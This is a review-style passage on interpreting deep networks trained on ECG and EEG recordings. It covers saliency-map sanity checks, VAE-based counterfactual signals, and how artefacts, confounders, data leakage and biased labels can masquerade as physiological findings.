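In *A deep learning approach identifies new ECG features*, Aufiero, Bleijendaal and colleagues (2022) studied congenital long QT syndrome, an inherited disorder that slows repolarisation and can cause fatal arrhythmias. Doctors diagnose it mainly from a long corrected QT interval, but only 39% to 51% of the patients in this sample had one, depending on the gene affected. The team instead labelled the ECGs using genetic test results, so the networks could learn signs that doctors miss.

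The Amsterdam data included 172 patients with type 1, 214 with type 2, 72 with type 3 and 10,000 controls. The best networks reached AUCs of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.89 for the three types. On patients from Leuven, Belgium, 32 with type 1 and 80 with type 2, they reached 0.90 and 0.89. They did about as well on people whose corrected QT fell in the range where patients and controls overlap, so they were probably using more than corrected QT.

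However, the map highlighted the start of the QRS complex. This would be surprising, because the QRS complex comes from depolarisation, and cardiologists think that types 1 and 2 affect only repolarisation. The team then compared the median QRS complex in lead I and found it was 0.17 to 0.25 millivolts lower in patients. They did not test whether this height could identify patients, or whether it added information beyond the QT interval. Obesity also lowers the QRS complex, and they had no data on the controls' body mass index.

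The map has several problems. The team made it from 100 controls that the networks had classified correctly, and no patients. They used the first convolutional layer, which responds only to simple shapes, because they could not trace the deeper layers back to the ECG. They also scored each wave by the highest map value in a fixed window around the R peak, and the window for the T wave ended 380 milliseconds after the peak. If the QRS complex starts about 40 milliseconds before the peak, as their own window for it assumes, any QT interval longer than about 420 milliseconds ends outside the T wave window. The controls' corrected QT averaged 411 milliseconds, so the analysis must often have cut off the end of the T wave, where a long QT interval shows, or come close to doing so.

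The marked region could also have a more ordinary explanation. The QT interval begins at the start of the QRS complex, so a network that measures the interval has to find that point. Hicks and colleagues' maps marked it when their network was only measuring the QT interval. Aufiero and colleagues may have found a real abnormality of depolarisation, but their map fits QT prolongation, the oldest known sign of the disease, about as well.

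### Scrambling the network

Before these ECG studies appeared, research on images had shown that a map can look convincing without depending on the network's learned weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced these weights in image-recognition networks with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that explains what the network has learned should become unrecognisable. Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM maps did change, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM produced practically the same picture throughout.

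Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave intermediate results. The signs of their scores became random almost at once, but the outline of a bird in the photograph stayed visible because both methods multiply by the input, which still contained the bird. In another test, the team shuffled the labels of the training images so that a network could only memorise them. Some maps from that network still looked plausible. An edge detector, which uses no network, also produced pictures much like some of the maps.

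*A deep learning approach identifies new ECG features* names guided Grad-CAM as its method, but the procedure it describes is closer to ordinary Grad-CAM, so the 2018 result doesn't transfer directly. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also showed that the test's outcome depends on the task. With images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation marked the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. Failing the original test is therefore a reason to be cautious about a method, but it doesn't prove that the method never works.

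### Tests on ECG networks

Maps are hard to judge because nobody knows which samples a trained network uses, so Wagner and colleagues chose tasks whose answer has a known location. They trained two kinds of network to measure the height of the P, R or T wave and checked where each map peaked. Integrated gradients, LRP and Grad-CAM all put most weight on the R peak even when the task was to measure another wave. According to the paper's text, only saliency peaked in the right place in all six experiments, but according to one figure caption, every method favoured the QRS complex.

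Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, checked maps against medical guidelines. They trained one network for each of four conditions and measured the share of each map's total that fell in the region the guidelines recommend inspecting. For slow conduction between the atria and ventricles, that region is the PR interval, from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex. For ischaemia, or poor blood supply, it is the ST segment. Both regions are low and flat. For the other two conditions, a block in the right or left branch of the heart's conduction system, it is the tall QRS complex. The table gives the share in per cent for some of the 13 methods and for two maps that involve no network.

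| Map | PR interval | ST segment | QRS, right block | QRS, left block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 34 | 38 | 32 | 32 |
| Height of the trace itself | 12 | 35 | 61 | 47 |
| Gradient | 64 | 33 | 68 | 70 |
| Gradient × input | 57 | 48 | 90 | 86 |
| Integrated gradients | 28 | 29 | 96 | 81 |
| LRP | 50 | 5 | 97 | 94 |
| LRP, using only the input's sign | 71 | 64 | 87 | 75 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) looks almost perfect when the important region is the QRS complex and nearly useless when it is the ST segment. Its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with the height of the trace, so it does well when the important region is tall. Replacing the input's size with its sign largely fixed this problem. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than random scores in at least one condition.

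These figures measure agreement with doctors, but an accurate network could be using features that doctors don't. This makes the test somewhat unsuitable for discovery, because a method would lose points for correctly marking an unknown feature outside the guideline region. Still, the tendency to highlight tall waves is a good reason to doubt any apparent discovery that a map places on the QRS complex.

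In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) evaluated maps without a known correct map to compare them with. They required a map to be clear, meaning that it points to consistent features, and sound, meaning that it reflects how the network reaches its prediction. Using averaged beats from 873,710 ECGs, they trained ten networks to recognise each of nine common diagnoses, starting each network from different random weights. The average AUC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. They then tested 12 attribution methods on these 90 networks in four experiments.

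They began by comparing the methods on the same network and ECG. Closely related methods produced similar maps, with a correlation of up to 0.96, but correlations between different families were low throughout. Arends and colleagues don't count this disagreement as an error, since the methods measure different quantities. But a researcher who tries several methods will get several maps to choose from.

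Next they compared maps from networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For most methods the average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65. SmoothGrad, which averages saliency over noisy copies of the recording, had the highest at 0.82, and guided Grad-CAM had the lowest at 0.29. Low agreement could reflect a real difference between the networks, because two equally accurate networks may use different features, but the result is discouraging for discovery either way.

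They also repeated the scrambling test on a single network for atrial fibrillation. All the maps lost most of their resemblance to the originals within three steps, but the saliency, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation maps kept some resemblance even when every layer was random. Saliency had passed this test on images.

The last experiment replaced the samples that each map ranked highest with values interpolated from their neighbours plus a little noise. If a map is right, the network's performance should drop quickly. With 30% of the samples replaced, the AUC was about 0.50 for SmoothGrad, 0.65 for saliency, gradient × input and DeepLiftSHAP, and about 0.75 for most of the others. It was still 0.92 for Grad-CAM, so the network performed well without most of the samples that Grad-CAM had marked. The test probably favours gradient methods, because they give the highest ranks to samples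 where a small disturbance changes the score most, and the test then disturbs those samples. Even so, 0.92 is a poor result for Grad-CAM, which was used to find the downslope in 2021 and to look for it again in 2023.

No method did well on every test. SmoothGrad did best in two of the experiments, but part of its map remained when the network's weights were random. Grad-CAM's map disappeared with random weights, as it should, but it highlighted samples that had little effect on the network's output. Gradient × input perhaps has the best overall record. Its map also disappeared with random weights, corrupting the samples it ranked highest clearly worsened the network's predictions, and it was the only unmodified method in Gumpfer and colleagues' comparison to beat random scores on all four conditions. However, its maps still correlated with the height of the trace, at 0.57. Arends and colleagues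 recommend treating attribution maps as "exploratory tools rather than definitive explanations", with checks specific to each task.

### One location, many patterns

Even a perfectly faithful map would only show a location. Arends and colleagues point out that a T wave marked in red could mean that the network uses the QT interval, the height of the wave or its shape. Each would be a different hypothesis about the heart and would need a different measurement to test. Wagner and colleagues add that a map doesn't show whether a high or a low voltage at the marked place favours the diagnosis.

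The downslope of the R wave is ambiguous in the same way. Its average steepness is the difference in height between the R and S waves divided by the time between them, so a taller R wave, a deeper S wave or a shorter interval would each make it steeper. The network might also respond to a small notch in the downslope, which none of these three numbers would capture. Hicks and colleagues' regression included the heights and timings together and could not distinguish between these possibilities.

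Some properties of a signal have no specific location. An irregular heartbeat is a pattern in the timing of many beats, and the balance of frequencies in an EEG belongs to a whole stretch of recording. Beer and colleagues accept that their maps are mostly useful for local features. The maps also score each sample separately, although a diagnosis often depends on a combination of features. Arends and colleagues give the example of a raised ST segment in leads V2 and V3, which can be harmless on its own but suggests ischaemia when other leads show the opposite change.

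A marked region may also carry no information about the outcome by itself. When the task was to measure the height of a wave, Hicks and colleagues' maps gave some weight to flat parts of the trace, probably because the network used the baseline as a zero point. Statisticians use the term "suppressor" for a variable that helps only by correcting another one, and in a map it looks the same as a real sign of disease.

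Arends and colleagues rank explanations on a scale from 0, a bare prediction, to 5, an account like an expert's. Attribution maps are at level 1. Level 2 requires showing how a change in the ECG would change the prediction, for example by artificially shortening the PR interval and showing that the network's confidence in a normal rhythm increases.

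## Generating altered signals to see the shape a network responds to

Shortening the PR interval by hand is only useful if someone already suspects that the interval matters. To find a change that nobody has thought of, researchers can use a generative model, a network that produces artificial recordings, to search for a counterfactual signal, an altered version of a real recording that changes the trained network's prediction. An attribution map might highlight the T wave, but a counterfactual laid over the original could show the T wave getting flatter, which researchers can measure.

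Adjusting each sample of the recording directly to raise the predicted risk usually produces a faint, jagged disturbance that changes the prediction but shows nothing a doctor could describe. This happens because a trace with thousands of samples can change in thousands of ways, few of which resemble any change in a heart. A generative model limits the changes to differences like those between real recordings.

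### The variational autoencoder

Much of the ECG work uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses a recording x into a short list of numbers, the latent vector z, and the decoder turns z back into a recording. Training needs no diagnoses, because the correct output is the recording itself.

For each latent number, the encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. During training, the number itself is a random draw:

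z_i = μ_i + σ_i · ε_i, where ε_i comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1

The decoder therefore receives slightly different numbers each time and has to produce similar recordings from nearby latent vectors. As a result, gradually changing a latent number changes the decoded recording smoothly.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = (difference between x and the decoded recording) + β · Σ_i KL_i

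KL_i = ½ (μ_i² + σ_i² − 1 − ln σ_i²)

The first term is small when the copy closely matches the original. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution for each latent number is from a standard normal one. If μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every recording, this term is zero, but the latent number carries no information. Passing information to the decoder therefore increases the term, for example to about 3.8 when μ = 2 and σ = 0.1.

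The weight β sets that cost, and an ordinary VAE has β = 1. A higher β tends to preserve only the properties that vary most between recordings. It also tends to separate these properties into different latent numbers, because the numbers are independent under the standard normal distribution. Ideally, one number would then control the height of the T wave and another the width of the QRS complex. Researchers call such latent numbers disentangled.

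If β is too high, the copies become blurred. *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models* (Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the second term with β·|KL − C|, where KL is the total over all latent numbers and β is 10. The allowance C starts at zero and grows during training, so the VAE learns the main factors first and finer ones later. Neither version of the loss refers to physiology, so a factor may not match anything a cardiologist would name.

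### Moving towards higher risk

Let D be the decoder and r(x) the risk that a predictive network assigns to a recording. The guided change repeats one small step:

z_(k+1) = z_k + η · ∇_z r(D(z_k))

The gradient ∇_z r gives how fast the predicted risk rises as each latent number increases, and η sets the size of the step. Researchers encode a real recording, then repeatedly take a step and decode the new vector until the prediction has changed enough. The weights of both networks stay fixed throughout.

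Here is a toy example with two latent numbers. The first sets the height of the T wave, 0.3 + 0.2·z₁ millivolts, and the second sets the duration of the QRS complex, 90 + 20·z₂ milliseconds. Suppose the network's score for the decoded beat is

s = −2 − 2·z₁ + z₂²

and the predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It is easier to follow the gradient of s, which points the same way as the gradient of the risk and equals (−2, 2·z₂). From the starting point (1, 0.4), with η = 0.25, the first step adds 0.25 × (−2, 0.8) = (−0.5, 0.2).

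| Step | z₁ | z₂ | T-wave height | QRS duration | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 mV | 98 ms | 2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 mV | 102 ms | 7% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 mV | 108 ms | 23% |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1.35 | 0.2 mV | 117 ms | 69% |

The overlay would show a flatter T wave and a wider QRS complex, both specific enough to define and measure in other patients.

### A separate predictor, or one built on the factors

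The generator can explain a predictive network that researchers trained without it. Jang and Jo (2026) demonstrate this for atrial fibrillation in *ExECG*, a software package for explaining ECG networks. Their generator is a StyleGAN, which learns to produce recordings that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. In their example, the predicted probability of atrial fibrillation rose from 0.0005 to 0.7712. The P waves shrank and the RR intervals became irregular, as expected in atrial fibrillation. They also warn of irregular wave shapes that they could not attribute directly to the disease. A cardiologist can ignore these shapes because the signs of atrial fibrillation are known, but nobody could tell which changes to ignore if the sign were unknown.

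Obermeyer and colleagues also altered heartbeats in their search for a marker of sudden cardiac death.

Explaining a separate network doesn't change its accuracy, but the altered signals then depend on the generator as well as the predictor. The alternative is to use the latent numbers as the predictor's input, so that the decoder can draw everything the predictor receives. Kuznetsov, Moskalenko and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Feature Generation in ECG Using a Variational Autoencoder*, compressed a single heartbeat into 25 features, many of which they could interpret.

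Van de Leur and colleagues in Utrecht developed the best-known version, FactorECG. According to the review *Quest for the ideal assessment of electrical ventricular dyssynchrony*, they trained it on 1.1 million ECGs and obtained 21 factors, which they used in conventional prediction models. The same group later applied it to 1,306 ECGs from patients about to receive a pacemaker that coordinates the two ventricles. FactorECG predicted death, a heart transplant or the need for a mechanical pump with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.57 for European guideline criteria. The original version accepted only averaged beats from one manufacturer's software, so *External validation of an explainable electrocardiogram-only deep learning algorithm* had to use a retrained version.

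The Utrecht work suggested that a predictor built on such factors could perform as well as an unconstrained network, but Patlatzoglou and colleagues found that such a predictor performed worse, at least on their three tasks.

### The price of a predictor that people can read

Patlatzoglou and colleagues used 1.17 million ECGs from a Boston hospital and 2.2 million from primary care in Brazil. Software reduced each recording to a median beat, a single typical heartbeat in eight leads (the other four are combinations of these). The best VAE used 80 latent numbers and reproduced beats with a typical error of only 0.006 millivolts.

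The tasks were to estimate age, identify sex and predict death within five years. For each task, the team compared unconstrained networks with three predictors that received only the latent numbers: a small neural network, a linear model and a network called SCAN. SCAN can estimate age from the latent numbers. It can also produce typical latent numbers for a given age, and the decoder then turns those numbers into a heartbeat. These are the results on Boston test data.

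| Predictor and input | Age, average error in years | Sex, AUC | Death, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network, 10-second ECG | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Unconstrained network, median beat | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Unconstrained network, VAE's copy of the beat | 8.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Small network, latent numbers | 8.38 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear model, latent numbers | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| SCAN, latent numbers | 10.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

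The linear model predicts death with an AUC 0.11 below the best network's, losing about 30% of that network's advantage over guessing. Reducing the recording to one beat accounts for 0.03 of the 0.11, presumably because it removes the rhythm, and the VAE's compression accounts for another 0.03.

Switching to a linear model causes the largest single drop in all three tasks. Patlatzoglou and colleagues take this as a sign that the factors still mix several properties. But a linear model would also fail with perfectly separate factors if, for example, unusually short and unusually long intervals both raised the risk. The small network avoids this drop, but it is again a black box, even if the decoder can draw its inputs.

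SCAN's pictures of ageing included a longer PR interval and a lower QRS complex, and its pictures of higher mortality risk included a broader QRS complex and flat or inverted T waves. Cardiologists already knew these signs, so the results are reassuring about the method but aren't a discovery. SCAN is the least accurate model in the table, so its pictures leave out much of what the best network had learned.

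### Signals that no body would produce

Some of the most careful tests of counterfactual signals come from EEG research. In *Explaining Deep EEG Emotion Classifiers with Central Counterfactuals*, Inserra, Chalmeti and colleagues (2026) trained networks on recordings from 23 people who watched film clips and then rated their emotions. One network predicted high or low arousal, and the other high or low valence, which is how pleasant the emotion was. With a fixed threshold, the networks' balanced accuracy was only 52% for arousal and 55% for valence, compared with 50% for guessing. The study is therefore more informative about the method than about emotion.

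The team altered the recordings that the networks had classified correctly, 217 for arousal and 214 for valence. To keep the results realistic, they measured amplitude, power in each frequency band and the coupling between electrodes in real recordings, and penalised altered recordings whose values fell outside the usual ranges. Anyone can run a similar check by comparing the known features of an altered recording with those of real ones. The check can miss unrealistic signals, because values that are each ordinary can still form an impossible combination.

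Only 15 counterfactuals for arousal and 17 for valence passed the amplitude and band-power checks and were also confidently classified and typical of the target class. Real recordings passed the same two physiological checks more than 90% of the time.

The realism penalties can also create patterns unrelated to the prediction. In a worked example, the altered EEG had 91% more alpha amplitude at one electrode, which could be mistaken for a finding about arousal. Inserra and colleagues also ran a control with the same penalties but no instruction to change the prediction, and it changed the band amplitudes in almost exactly the same way (correlation 0.9999). The extra alpha came from correcting the decoder's errors. Any study that uses such penalties should include this control.

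Another option is to build the altered signal from real recordings, as *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) does for ECGs. Inserra and colleagues tested a method that replaces the signals at some electrodes with those from another person. It reached the target class about as often as their own method (for 188 of the valence recordings, compared with 190). Every piece of such a signal is real, but the combination may not be. The method can also only show differences that exist between people in the dataset.

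### Decoders that smooth away detail

A decoder can only produce shapes that it has learned to reproduce. Patlatzoglou and colleagues found that even their most detailed VAE dropped faint, high-frequency components. They also showed that a copy can closely match the original and still lack useful information. Copies from a VAE with 18 informative latent numbers had a median correlation of 0.98 with the originals, compared with 0.99 for a VAE with 51. But when a small network estimated age from the latent numbers, its error fell from 9.71 years with the first VAE to 8.52 years with the second.

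Researchers can check the VAE's copies by running them, unaltered, through the predictive network. The Boston network trained on original beats did 9.15% worse on the copies, averaged over the three tasks. A network trained on the copies was only 5.19% worse than the original network, so part of the first drop came from unfamiliar input and the rest from missing information. The missing detail could be muscle noise or an undiscovered sign of disease. Researchers could subtract each copy from its original and test whether the remainder predicts the outcome.

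In the EEG study, the decoder reproduced only about 47% of the variation in the signal. Reconstructing the signals without deliberately altering them changed 24% of the arousal predictions and 38% of the valence predictions. Researchers should therefore count a change of prediction only if the network makes the same prediction for the original signal and its unaltered reconstruction.

They should also run the altered recording back through the whole network, because a latent vector can apparently have a high predicted risk even if the signal decoded from it does not. Every alteration that Inserra and colleagues made in latent space reached the target class with confidence. But with their basic method, only 15 of 164 arousal recordings and 35 of 133 valence recordings were still in the target class after decoding and re-encoding. Their full method, which also pulls the alteration towards typical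 members of the target class, raised these numbers to 93 and 109.

### Changes that travel together

In the toy example, the T wave and the QRS complex changed at the same time, so the overlay doesn't show how much each one matters. Changing them separately shows this. Flattening only the T wave, to 0.2 millivolts, raises the predicted risk from 2% to 30%, while widening only the QRS complex, to 117 milliseconds, raises it to 10%. Researchers can do the same with a real ECG by using the counterfactual to choose which features to edit, then editing the trace by hand.

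Some features of an ECG change together in the body, as the QT interval and heart rate do, so a VAE trained on real ECGs may well learn a factor that changes both. *Learning Sex-specific Latent Factors from Single-Lead ECG Signals Using a Variational Autoencoder* describes an attempt to reduce this mixing by giving the decoder each person's age, body mass index and blood pressure. The latent numbers are then less likely to encode these variables, but this doesn't help with variables the decoder isn't given.

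### Different starting recordings

Suppose the toy example had started from (1, −0.4), a beat with the same T wave and a QRS complex of 82 milliseconds. The T wave would flatten and the risk would rise by the same amounts as before, but the QRS complex would narrow to 63 milliseconds. A researcher who looked only at the original beat would conclude that the network responds to a wide QRS complex, while one who looked only at this beat would conclude that it responds to a narrow one. Averaging the two beats would show no change in the QRS complex, because its average width is 90 milliseconds both before and after the alteration.

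Researchers should start from many recordings, chosen in advance, and report how often each property increases and how often it decreases. Inserra and colleagues did this for 183 recordings that they altered from high to low arousal. After they subtracted the changes in the control, amplitude rose in 41% to 73% of recordings, depending on the electrode and frequency band. They found no consistent pattern across the scalp.

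The team did find a consistent pattern in time. The networks received the EEG in six-second windows, and all 202 changes of prediction that the team tested still occurred when the alterations were confined to the first and last 250 milliseconds of each window. The researchers chose where to cut the windows, so those moments had no special meaning for the brain. The networks were sensitive to how the team divided the recording, which the accuracy figures alone would not have shown.

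### Hypnos and the step to sparse features

The next step might be to generate signals from a single learned feature of a foundation model. Carter and Tarassenko (2026) propose this for sleep in *Hypnos*. They trained their model on more than 20,000 overnight recordings of up to eight signals, including EEG, ECG and breathing. A tokenizer (an encoder and decoder pair) converts each second of a signal into a few codes from a fixed list. A larger network then predicts the codes for the next second, much as a language model predicts the next word.

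Carter and Tarassenko show that, on a dataset not used in training, a linear model built on the learned representation agreed with the technicians' sleep stages better than networks trained specifically for that task (a kappa of 0.80 against 0.75, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance). They also show that Hypnos can generate plausible signals. When given a minute of ECG with atrial fibrillation, it produced continuations with more irregular heartbeats than when given a minute of regular rhythm from the same patient.

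For the discovery step, Carter and Tarassenko propose looking for sparse features, like the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder, that predict later heart disease or neurodegeneration, and then generating signals to see what those features represent. They had no suitable data on later disease and have not demonstrated either part.

It would also differ from the methods above because Hypnos continues a recording instead of altering it. Each continuation is partly random, so researchers would have to generate many with the feature raised and many without it to see a reliable difference. The tokenizer also limits what they could see. Its average signal-to-noise ratio is 15.5 decibels for the ECG but only 9.1 for the EEG, so the error in a copied EEG has about an eighth of the signal's power. If a feature seemed to track sleep spindles, a sensible first test would be to count the spindles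 in real recordings and in the tokenizer's copies.

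## Artefacts, confounders and data leaks that look like physiology

A network will respond to anything in a recording that helps it match the labels, including things that have nothing to do with the body. The EEG networks that Inserra and colleagues studied responded to the edges of six-second windows, which the researchers had cut themselves. A pattern like this can be statistically real, in the sense that it would turn up again in new data of the same kind, and still be the wrong finding. This mostly happens in four ways:

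1. Recording artefact: the pattern comes from the equipment, the electrodes or some other part of the body, and happens to accompany the outcome.
2. Confounder or consequence of care: the pattern does come from the organ under study, but it reflects the patient's age, sex, drugs or past operations instead of the disease.
3. Data leakage: information from the test data is already present in the training data, usually because the same people are in both.
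4. Misleading label: the network predicts the label correctly, but the label records something other than the outcome, such as which patients doctors sent for a scan.

Each problem needs its own test, because a pattern can pass the tests for three of them and fail the fourth.

### Recording artefacts

The hospitals in *Electrocardiogram-based mortality prediction in patients with COVID-19 using machine learning* used different ECG machines with different filter settings. The researchers normalised the recordings for each hospital but warn that the differences may still have biased their network. If one hospital took the sickest patients, a network that recognised that hospital's filter settings would predict death fairly well. Electrode position also affects the recording, and in *Reliable Deep Learning–Based Detection of Misplaced Chest Electrodes During Electrocardiogram Recording*, Rjoob,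 Bond and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect when chest electrodes were misplaced. If staff misplace electrodes more often in emergencies, signs of misplacement will also predict who is seriously ill.

Researchers can check whether a learned representation contains such traces by training a simple classifier to predict where each recording came from. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) did this with five EEG foundation models and two datasets, one Western (88 recordings) and one South Korean (1,187 recordings). The classifier identified the dataset with an AUC of 1.000 for every model, and the AUC fell to about 0.5 when Zare shuffled the dataset labels. For one model, the AUC was still 0.999 after Zare filtered the recordings to 0.5–40 hertz and rescaled every segment to the same amplitude, so mains hum and amplifier settings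 can't be the whole explanation.

The same representations were mediocre at the medical task. Within the Korean data, they distinguished normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia with AUCs between 0.53 and 0.68, while simple hand-engineered features reached 0.73. If someone pooled the two datasets and most of the dementia patients came from one of them, a network could score very well on diagnosis just by telling the datasets apart.

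This test has two weaknesses. The datasets differ simultaneously in equipment, electrode arrangement, processing, population and diagnoses, so a high AUC doesn't show which difference the classifier detected. A representation can also contain information that the final prediction ignores. *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that one model strongly encoded which electrode a signal came from, but didn't use this information in its classifications. For ECGs, *Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes measuring how strongly representations cluster by dataset and by diagnosis, which at least shows whether dataset or diagnosis is more prominent.

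A more decisive test is to record new patients and controls on other equipment and check whether the pattern still separates them. Using a single machine from the start gives only partial protection. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, which concerns a medical imaging method, points out that a single device changes as its sensor wears or its software is updated. If researchers record all the patients first and the controls later, a network can separate the groups by date. Using many devices helps only if each one records a similar mix of patients and controls.

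### Confounders and the consequences of care

The Mayo Clinic networks showed that an ECG contains enough information to estimate a person's age and sex. Any disease that is more common in older men is therefore partly predictable from the ECG, even if the disease itself does not affect the ECG.

Oberdier, Neri and colleagues (2025), in *Sudden cardiac arrest prediction via deep learning electrocardiogram analysis*, examined how much of the risk associated with age and sex the ECG already encodes. At a hospital in Taiwan, they compared 221 people who had an ECG in the last day before a cardiac arrest with 1,046 controls who had visited the emergency department but had no cardiac arrest. A network given the ECG, age and sex had an AUC of 0.774, compared with 0.775 for the ECG alone. They conclude that the ECG accounts for what age and sex contribute to the prediction.

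However, this result could be due entirely to their choice of controls, whom they selected to resemble the cases in age and sex. The average ages were 68.5 and 69.7 years, so age could hardly have helped prediction. The match on sex was looser (66% of the cases and 52% of the controls were men), but sex alone would still have predicted arrest with an AUC of only about 0.57. Dropping two variables that carry so little information in this sample can't show that the ECG replaces them. Testing whether the network's score predicts arrest among people of the same age and sex would be more informative.

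The timing of the ECGs is a bigger problem. The cases' ECGs came from the day before the arrest, whereas the controls' ECGs were between one month and two years away from their hospital visit. Someone who has an ECG the day before a cardiac arrest is probably already ill, so the network may have recognised acute illness or the drugs that doctors give for it. Oberdier and colleagues also trained networks on cases with older ECGs:

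| Time from ECG to arrest | AUC |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 day | 0.774 |
| Up to 1 week | 0.760 |
| Up to 1 month | 0.734 |
| 1 day to 1 month | 0.654 |
| 1 month to 1 year | 0.574 |

They interpret the last row as evidence that a chronic process leads to the arrest and is detectable up to a year ahead. But this is the only row in which the cases' and controls' ECGs have roughly comparable timing, and its AUC is close to what guessing would give. The network also received sex as an input, and if this comparison had the same mix of men and women as the main one, sex alone would have given almost the same AUC.

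A network may detect the treatment for a disease rather than the disease itself. In *A deep learning phenome wide association study of the electrocardiogram*, Hughes, Theurer and colleagues (2025) trained a network on Stanford ECGs to detect 1,243 diagnoses listed in patients' records. Its highest AUC, 0.93, was for heart transplants and heart surgery, and its AUC for lung transplants was 0.89. A network trained to recognise severe heart failure could score well by finding people who had already had an operation for it. A pacemaker is even easier to detect, since it often produces a sharp spike just before the beats it triggers.

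Other traces of medical care are harder to see. *Disease-focused evaluation of AI-ECG tools* studied patients with a disease that thickens the heart muscle, and acknowledges that earlier operations and implanted defibrillators may have altered some of their ECGs. *ECG for high-throughput screening of multiple diseases* (2022) adds that a network might detect medication, other illnesses or lifestyle instead of the disease.

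Researchers can test for a confounder by holding it constant. They can compare patients and controls of the same age and sex, exclude people with implanted devices, or use only recordings from before the diagnosis and treatment. If the pattern then stops predicting the outcome, it probably reflected the confounder. This works only for variables that someone recorded, and drug histories are often incomplete.

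### Data leakage

An EEG recording lasts minutes or hours, and researchers usually cut it into segments of a few seconds to get more training examples. If they then split the segments at random into training and test sets, nearly every subject will have segments in both.

Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*. They studied 49 people with dementia due to Alzheimer's disease and 49 who complained of memory problems but had no measurable impairment. They cut five minutes of EEG from each person into two-second segments, up to 150 per person. A random tenfold split puts about 135 of each person's segments into the training data and leaves 15 for testing. The team used a published network design unchanged and tried both ways of splitting the data. A second experiment repeated the comparison with a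 network that detects epileptic seizures.

| Task | Accuracy, split by segment | Accuracy, split by person |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| Epileptic seizures | 79.1% | 65.1% |

Guessing gives 50% in both tasks. The Alzheimer's network had apparently learned to recognise 98 individuals and link each to a diagnosis, and it scored no better than chance on people it hadn't seen. The patients with Alzheimer's were ten years older on average than the comparison group, so even a network that only estimated age could have scored above chance.

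The seizure result is harder to explain because all 14 people in that experiment had both seizure and non-seizure segments, so recognising the person isn't enough to tell whether a segment contains a seizure. Brookshire and colleagues suggest that the network learned what each person's seizures look like, or that segments of a single seizure ended up in both the training and test data.

Brookshire and colleagues found that only 17 of 63 published studies using deep networks to detect disorders from EEGs clearly avoided this leak, in which data from the same person appear in both the training and test sets. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* describes another example in children with ADHD, where performance dropped sharply once researchers split the data by person.

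Leakage not only inflates accuracy but can also lead to false hypotheses. Attribution maps and altered signals from a network that has learned to recognise people would show what distinguishes one person from another, and researchers would mistake those differences for signs of disease. Identity can interfere with classification even without a leak. According to *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026), EEG foundation models strongly encode a person's identity. Removing that information from the representation improved classification by 6 to 12 percentage points in the main tests where a person's label could change between recordings.

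A simple test for this leak is to split the data by person and train again. This requires knowing which recordings come from the same person, but the Korean dataset that Zare used has no general patient identifiers. Its creators supply a separate list for avoiding overlap, and applying it removes 65 of the 237 recordings in the test set.

### Labels that record something else

Hughes and colleagues took their labels from diagnosis codes, which hospitals enter largely for billing. Their network detected heart failure with a low ejection fraction with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.94 when the same group had used ultrasound measurements as labels. Random label errors usually just lower the AUC like this, but errors that depend on the signal are more dangerous because they can create a pattern where none exists.

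Suppose that 1,000 people have an unusually tall T wave and 1,000 don't, and that 10% of each group have a diseased heart valve, so the height of the T wave is unrelated to the disease. But tall T waves worry doctors, who send 80% of the first group for an ultrasound scan and only 20% of the second. The records will therefore contain 80 cases of valve disease in the first group and 20 in the second. A network trained on these records would learn that a tall T wave quadruples the risk, only because doctors scanned four times as many people in that group.

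Leaving out everyone without a scan would fix this example but introduce a different selection bias. Shaulian and colleagues warn that much of the evidence on valve disease and cardiac amyloidosis (a build-up of abnormal protein in the heart) comes from patients who had both an ECG and imaging. These patients were referred for a reason and may not resemble the general population.

If doctors tend to record unexplained deaths at home as cardiac, a network that predicts "cardiac death" may partly be predicting who dies without a witness.

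A good way to detect such problems is to use a negative-control outcome, which the pattern should not predict if the proposed explanation is right, but which would share the suspected bias. In the T-wave example, researchers could use harmless liver cysts, which a heart scan sometimes reveals by chance. If 5% of each group have a cyst that a scan would show, the records will contain 40 cysts in the first group and 10 in the second. A tall T wave could not plausibly quadruple the risk of liver cysts, so the same ratio for valve disease should arouse suspicion. Obermeyer and colleagues used cardiac arrests with a non-arrhythmic cause in a similar way.

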